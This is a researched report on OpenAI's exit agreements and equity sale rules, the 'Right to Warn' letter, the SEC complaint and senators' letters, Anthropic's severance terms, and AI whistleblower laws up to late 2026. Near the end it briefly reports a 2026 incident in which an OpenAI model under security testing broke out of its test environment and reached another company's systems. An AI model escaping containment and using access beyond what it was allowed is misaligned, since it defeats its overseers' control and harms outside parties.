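Later in June, OpenAI posted a document in its equity management software setting out new rules, with equal sales limits and no forced redemptions. It also committed to revising its equity documents to rule out forced redemptions, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). A commitment to change the documents was more useful than a promise not to use the power, which later managers could forget or reinterpret.

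OpenAI also put former employees who worked for competitors in the same category as other former staff. It had earlier said it treated them separately because it had to share financial information with all sellers, but that duty evidently did not require separate treatment. OpenAI had chosen to separate them to protect its information, and now either accepted the risk or found another way to manage it.

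OpenAI did not say whether former staff could donate vested equity to charity under the new rules, as it had sometimes let current staff do. Such donations bring tax advantages. The terms CNBC described also did not include the commitment Piper had asked for in May, that OpenAI would not bar anyone from selling their equity because they had refused to sign a document or had criticised the company.

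The limited public evidence about later sales is encouraging. Fortune reported that the looser rules for the December 2024 tender offer might let even Anthropic's leaders sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reports that current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of stock in August 2025. That October, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock in a day, with a limit of $30 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. It is unclear how many of these sellers had already left, or whether any had refused to sign the exit agreement.

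There is little evidence either way for 2026. Nobody appears to have reported that OpenAI cancelled a Unit or blocked a sale over criticism, but someone still hoping to sell might be reluctant to complain. OpenAI was moving towards a stock market listing by May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). A listing would eventually let most holders sell without an invitation from the company.

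### The accusation that Altman lied to staff

In April 2025, Todor Markov, a researcher and former OpenAI employee, challenged Altman's denial in a three-page court declaration. It was attached to a request by twelve former staff, including Markov and Kokotajlo, to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported Markov's statement that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in forcing departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements.

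Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. A financial motive for the accusation is therefore unlikely. But he now worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the passages Goldman quotes include his conclusion but not the conversations or documents that led him to it. He also still held the equity nearly a year after OpenAI promised not to cancel it, which is a small piece of evidence in OpenAI's favour.

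OpenAI replied with a statement about its corporate structure, saying that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", but did not comment directly on the accusation. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, then refused to admit the brief, on the ground that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. She did not rule on whether Markov was right, OpenAI's lawyers never had to rebut his declaration, and he was never cross-examined on it.

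Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and Altman's honesty became one of its main subjects. The Associated Press reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that Altman testified he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Neither the testimony nor the *New Yorker*'s long investigation of Altman that April, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #16*, appears to have added anything about the exit agreements. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. The verdict was about timing, so it did not settle what Altman knew.

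## What followed for whistleblowers and for the accountability of AI companies

OpenAI's promises to former staff covered only its own agreements. On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking the whole industry for stronger commitments.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

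Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, while the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Neel Nanda, the only named signatory still at an AI company, said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at his former employer, Anthropic. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to show that it deserved public trust.

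The letter is closely linked to Piper's story. Kokotajlo helped organise it, and in his statement that day, which thezvi reprinted, he referred readers to the documents published in Vox.

The signatories argued that while governments have little oversight of AI companies, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much either, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

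1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and never punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Refrain from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

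The first principle addresses the exit agreement. It goes further than OpenAI's memo because it would also bar a company from shutting a critic out of a tender offer, which would hinder a vested benefit. But it protects only criticism related to risk, so a company could accept it and still forbid former staff from complaining about their pay.

Most of the argument was about confidential information. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought whistleblower protections were sensible in general but called this request "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff disclose dangerous secrets on their own judgement and would damage the trust that had allowed them to discuss AI risk in public. The letter was more careful than he implied, since under its terms staff should first use an adequate anonymous process wherever one existed. But it did not specify who would decide that the process had failed,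 so his objection still applies on that point.

OpenAI told Axios that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members (*OpenAI insiders' call*). A company hotline meets only part of the signatories' request, because they also wanted a way to report to regulators and an outside body.

Others complained that the signatories had revealed little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also offered the obvious reply, that the signatories couldn't say more because of agreements they had accepted as a condition of their jobs.

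Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher then at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, supported that reply in a comment on the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She wrote that a confidentiality agreement already rules out any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism draws on public information. If she is right, OpenAI's reversal in May freed people to give opinions but still barred them from sharing most of their evidence.

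Platformer also complained that such letters included little about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality doesn't fully explain the omissions, since people can write about that subject without trade secrets. The Washington Post published more specific allegations on 12 July, quoting OpenAI employees who said the company had "squeezed" its safety testing to launch GPT-4o on schedule. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) cited that report in a letter to Altman three weeks later.

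### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

By then one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that their representatives wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 1 July 2024, referring to a formal complaint they had recently filed. The complaint concerned the same kind of paperwork Vox had exposed. It is unclear whether Piper's story prompted the complainants, because they are anonymous.

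They relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which covers private companies as well as listed ones. It forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also allegedly could not disclose agreements that themselves broke securities law, and had to give up the money that Congress offers to people who report violations. The article gives one side's account, since it follows a letter by the complainants' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, whose book the site advertises.

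The published exit agreement plainly required signers to waive whistleblower rewards, as alleged. But it let them give information to government agencies, so the allegation that they needed consent to do so must rest on another contract. That is plausible because, according to Grassley, the complainants had also criticised OpenAI's employment agreements.

A waiver of rewards matters, even if it may look minor beside a lifelong ban on criticism, because whistleblowers often lose their careers and the reward is meant to make that risk bearable. The rule is narrow. A company could comply by letting staff talk freely to the SEC and still forbid them to criticize it to reporters. Kokotajlo's fear that OpenAI would handle AGI irresponsibly was not in itself a report of a securities violation, although it might have become one if he had evidence that the company misled investors about safety.

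The complainants wanted the SEC to make companies drop illegal NDAs, tell past and present staff that the terms were void, and pay fines even for violations they had already corrected. They also asked it to reward people who report such agreements, who could include the complainants themselves. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Washington Post that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". Her statement addressed the criticism in Vox but not the waiver of whistleblower rewards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements.

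### Questions from Congress

The clearest documentary link to Piper's reporting is a letter that Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators sent to Altman on 22 July 2024. It contained twelve questions, most of them about safety testing, security and computing power. The senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and cited Piper's article on the documents in a footnote to that question. They also asked him to commit to removing any other term that could penalise people for raising concerns, such as exclusion from tender offers. They had noticed that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether the company followed such rules itself.

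Kohn thought the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the effect on staff, according to *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024). He wanted to know what OpenAI was doing to become a company that "welcomes oversight".

Grassley's letter of 1 August was less directly connected to Vox's reporting. He cited the SEC complaint, the Right to Warn letter and the Washington Post. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023, and the number of times employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had granted each request. Any records OpenAI had kept of these requests would have provided a test of the allegation about prior consent.

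A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent their own letter. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) reports that they asked about the integrity hotline, the employee handbook and a letter to senators about the non-disparagement provisions, so OpenAI had apparently answered the senators on that subject by 8 August. None of these letters had legal force. The most visible result was a whistleblower bill that Grassley and Schatz sponsored the following year.

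### Former staff in policy and evaluation jobs

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that built on Piper's report and quoted the exit agreement from it, listed more than 500 former employees who might have signed secret non-disparagement agreements. Some of them held senior positions at the American and British government institutes for AI safety, at private evaluation groups and at Anthropic. The post argued that people can hardly evaluate or regulate a company they have legally promised not to criticise.

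Being on the list proved little about any individual, because its compilers knew who had worked at OpenAI but not who had signed. They removed three people who reported that they had never signed.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter, thought the post exaggerated the danger. He argued that people in policy jobs already avoid attacking particular companies so as not to look partisan, and that several of those jobs required them to give up their equity. He also disputed the post's reading of the clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on almost anything that might lower the company's value. Someone replied that an evaluator may occasionally need to speak out, and that an undisclosed personal reason to stay silent matters a great deal in those cases. Hilton agreed and added that the agreements did more damage the more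 prominent the signer was.

Barnes gave rare first-hand evidence, because she had signed the agreement and then gone into evaluation work. She had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, and fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Still, she thought signing had probably affected her somewhat, because she wanted companies to see her as someone who kept her agreements. In her experience, confidentiality, researchers' wish to remain neutral and AI companies' informal power did more to suppress criticism than the clause did. Her recollection can't establish how others behaved, but it suggests that the clause worked mostly by making conscientious people more cautious.

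The proposed remedy borrowed from the "warrant canary", a statement some internet companies publish saying that the government has never secretly ordered them to hand over customer data. They delete the statement if such an order arrives. Former OpenAI employees who were free of any non-disparagement agreement would say so publicly, making the silence of the rest more conspicuous.

This works only if most former employees who are free of the terms take part. Suppose 50 of 500 former employees are still bound. If all 450 others make the statement, everyone who stays silent is bound. If only half of them do, 50 of the 275 silent people are bound, or 18%. When the post appeared, only seven people had publicly reported being free of the terms. If only those seven had made the statement, 50 of the 493 silent people would be bound, or 10.1%, barely above the 10% an observer would have guessed before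 anyone spoke.

A former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, received an email releasing him from the non-disparagement clause, but he still had to keep the clause secret unless HR gave him permission to disclose it. A commenter warned that future contracts might require people to make a false statement, though a court seems unlikely to enforce that. A safety institute could avoid most of these problems by asking candidates about such agreements before hiring them and rejecting anyone who could not answer.

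### Other AI companies

In the summer of 2024 a LessWrong user wrote, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The user knew of no threat to vested equity.

In July, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish confirmed much of this. The company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity, which "would be highly unusual". Anthropic had begun removing the terms on 1 June, and he promised it would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

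McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on the point. A former employee replied that his had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it, so the old terms were stricter than McCandlish had made them sound. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that it would continue to honour mutual ones.

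Anthropic's severance agreements were closer to ordinary American practice than OpenAI's exit agreements. A startup founder in the discussion had received model severance letters from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. A person who refused Anthropic's offer lost severance pay but kept all vested equity. The effect on public debate could still be similar, because outsiders could not tell who had accepted.

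Anthropic began its changes ten days after Vox published OpenAI's documents. The timing suggests the story prompted them, but McCandlish did not give it as the reason. Much less public evidence exists about other companies. One former OpenAI employee had also worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and reported only a temporary ban on recruiting former colleagues there.

### Whistleblower law by December 2026

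California acted first, enacting SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The law does not protect statements to the press or the public.

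California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The danger they report must also arise from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve an AI giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

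SB 53 would have overridden OpenAI's non-disparagement clause where the clause blocked a protected report, but not its ban on public criticism. The law also has no general rule against making vested equity depend on signing an exit agreement. Kokotajlo feared the kind of loss of control the law describes, but as a governance researcher he might not have counted as a covered employee, and the definition of that term does not mention former employees.

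Another part of the law may help people like him more, because it requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who discovers that the company has ignored its plan can now report a breach of the law without having to show that disaster is likely. SB 53 also preserves the right of staff who are not covered employees to report such breaches under California's general whistleblower law.

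Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with directors at least quarterly. Companies had previously set up such channels voluntarily. By July 2024, Anthropic had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety policy, which an employee said people could still use after leaving. These channels help someone who trusts the directors to act, but Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence in the company.

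If a covered employee sues for retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. That could matter in disputes over motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Her case's only connection to the exit agreements is the difficulty of proving why a company acted.

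At the federal level, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and cover a wider range of concerns. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* justifies the bill partly by AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance agreements and NDAs. The bill expressly covers former employees and contractors, who could report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay.

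Under the bill, nobody could sign these rights away, so an exit agreement could not have stopped Kokotajlo from warning Congress or a regulator. If OpenAI had then retaliated by blocking him from a tender offer, he would have had a good claim, because the bill also forbids discrimination in "post-employment" conditions. But the bill would not clearly have helped him in April 2024. It protects people who provide information or take part in an investigation, and he had not yet reported anything to an official when he risked his equity by refusing to sign. The bill also leaves companies free to restrict criticism in the press. A general expectation that OpenAI would behave badly near AGI might not count as a "specific" danger, although Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe under that standard.

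They give a more concrete example from 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing security tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They write that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. They describe New York as an exception, since most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. In September 2026 New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

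The federal bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the original bill in mid-October.

European law goes further on public statements. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers former workers, prevents contracts from waiving its protections, and protects public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public interest. The person reporting must still have reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a breach of the law. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose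 models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious failure to do so could be a breach. The directive would have overridden OpenAI's terms for disclosures it protects, but a researcher employed in San Francisco might struggle to rely on it.
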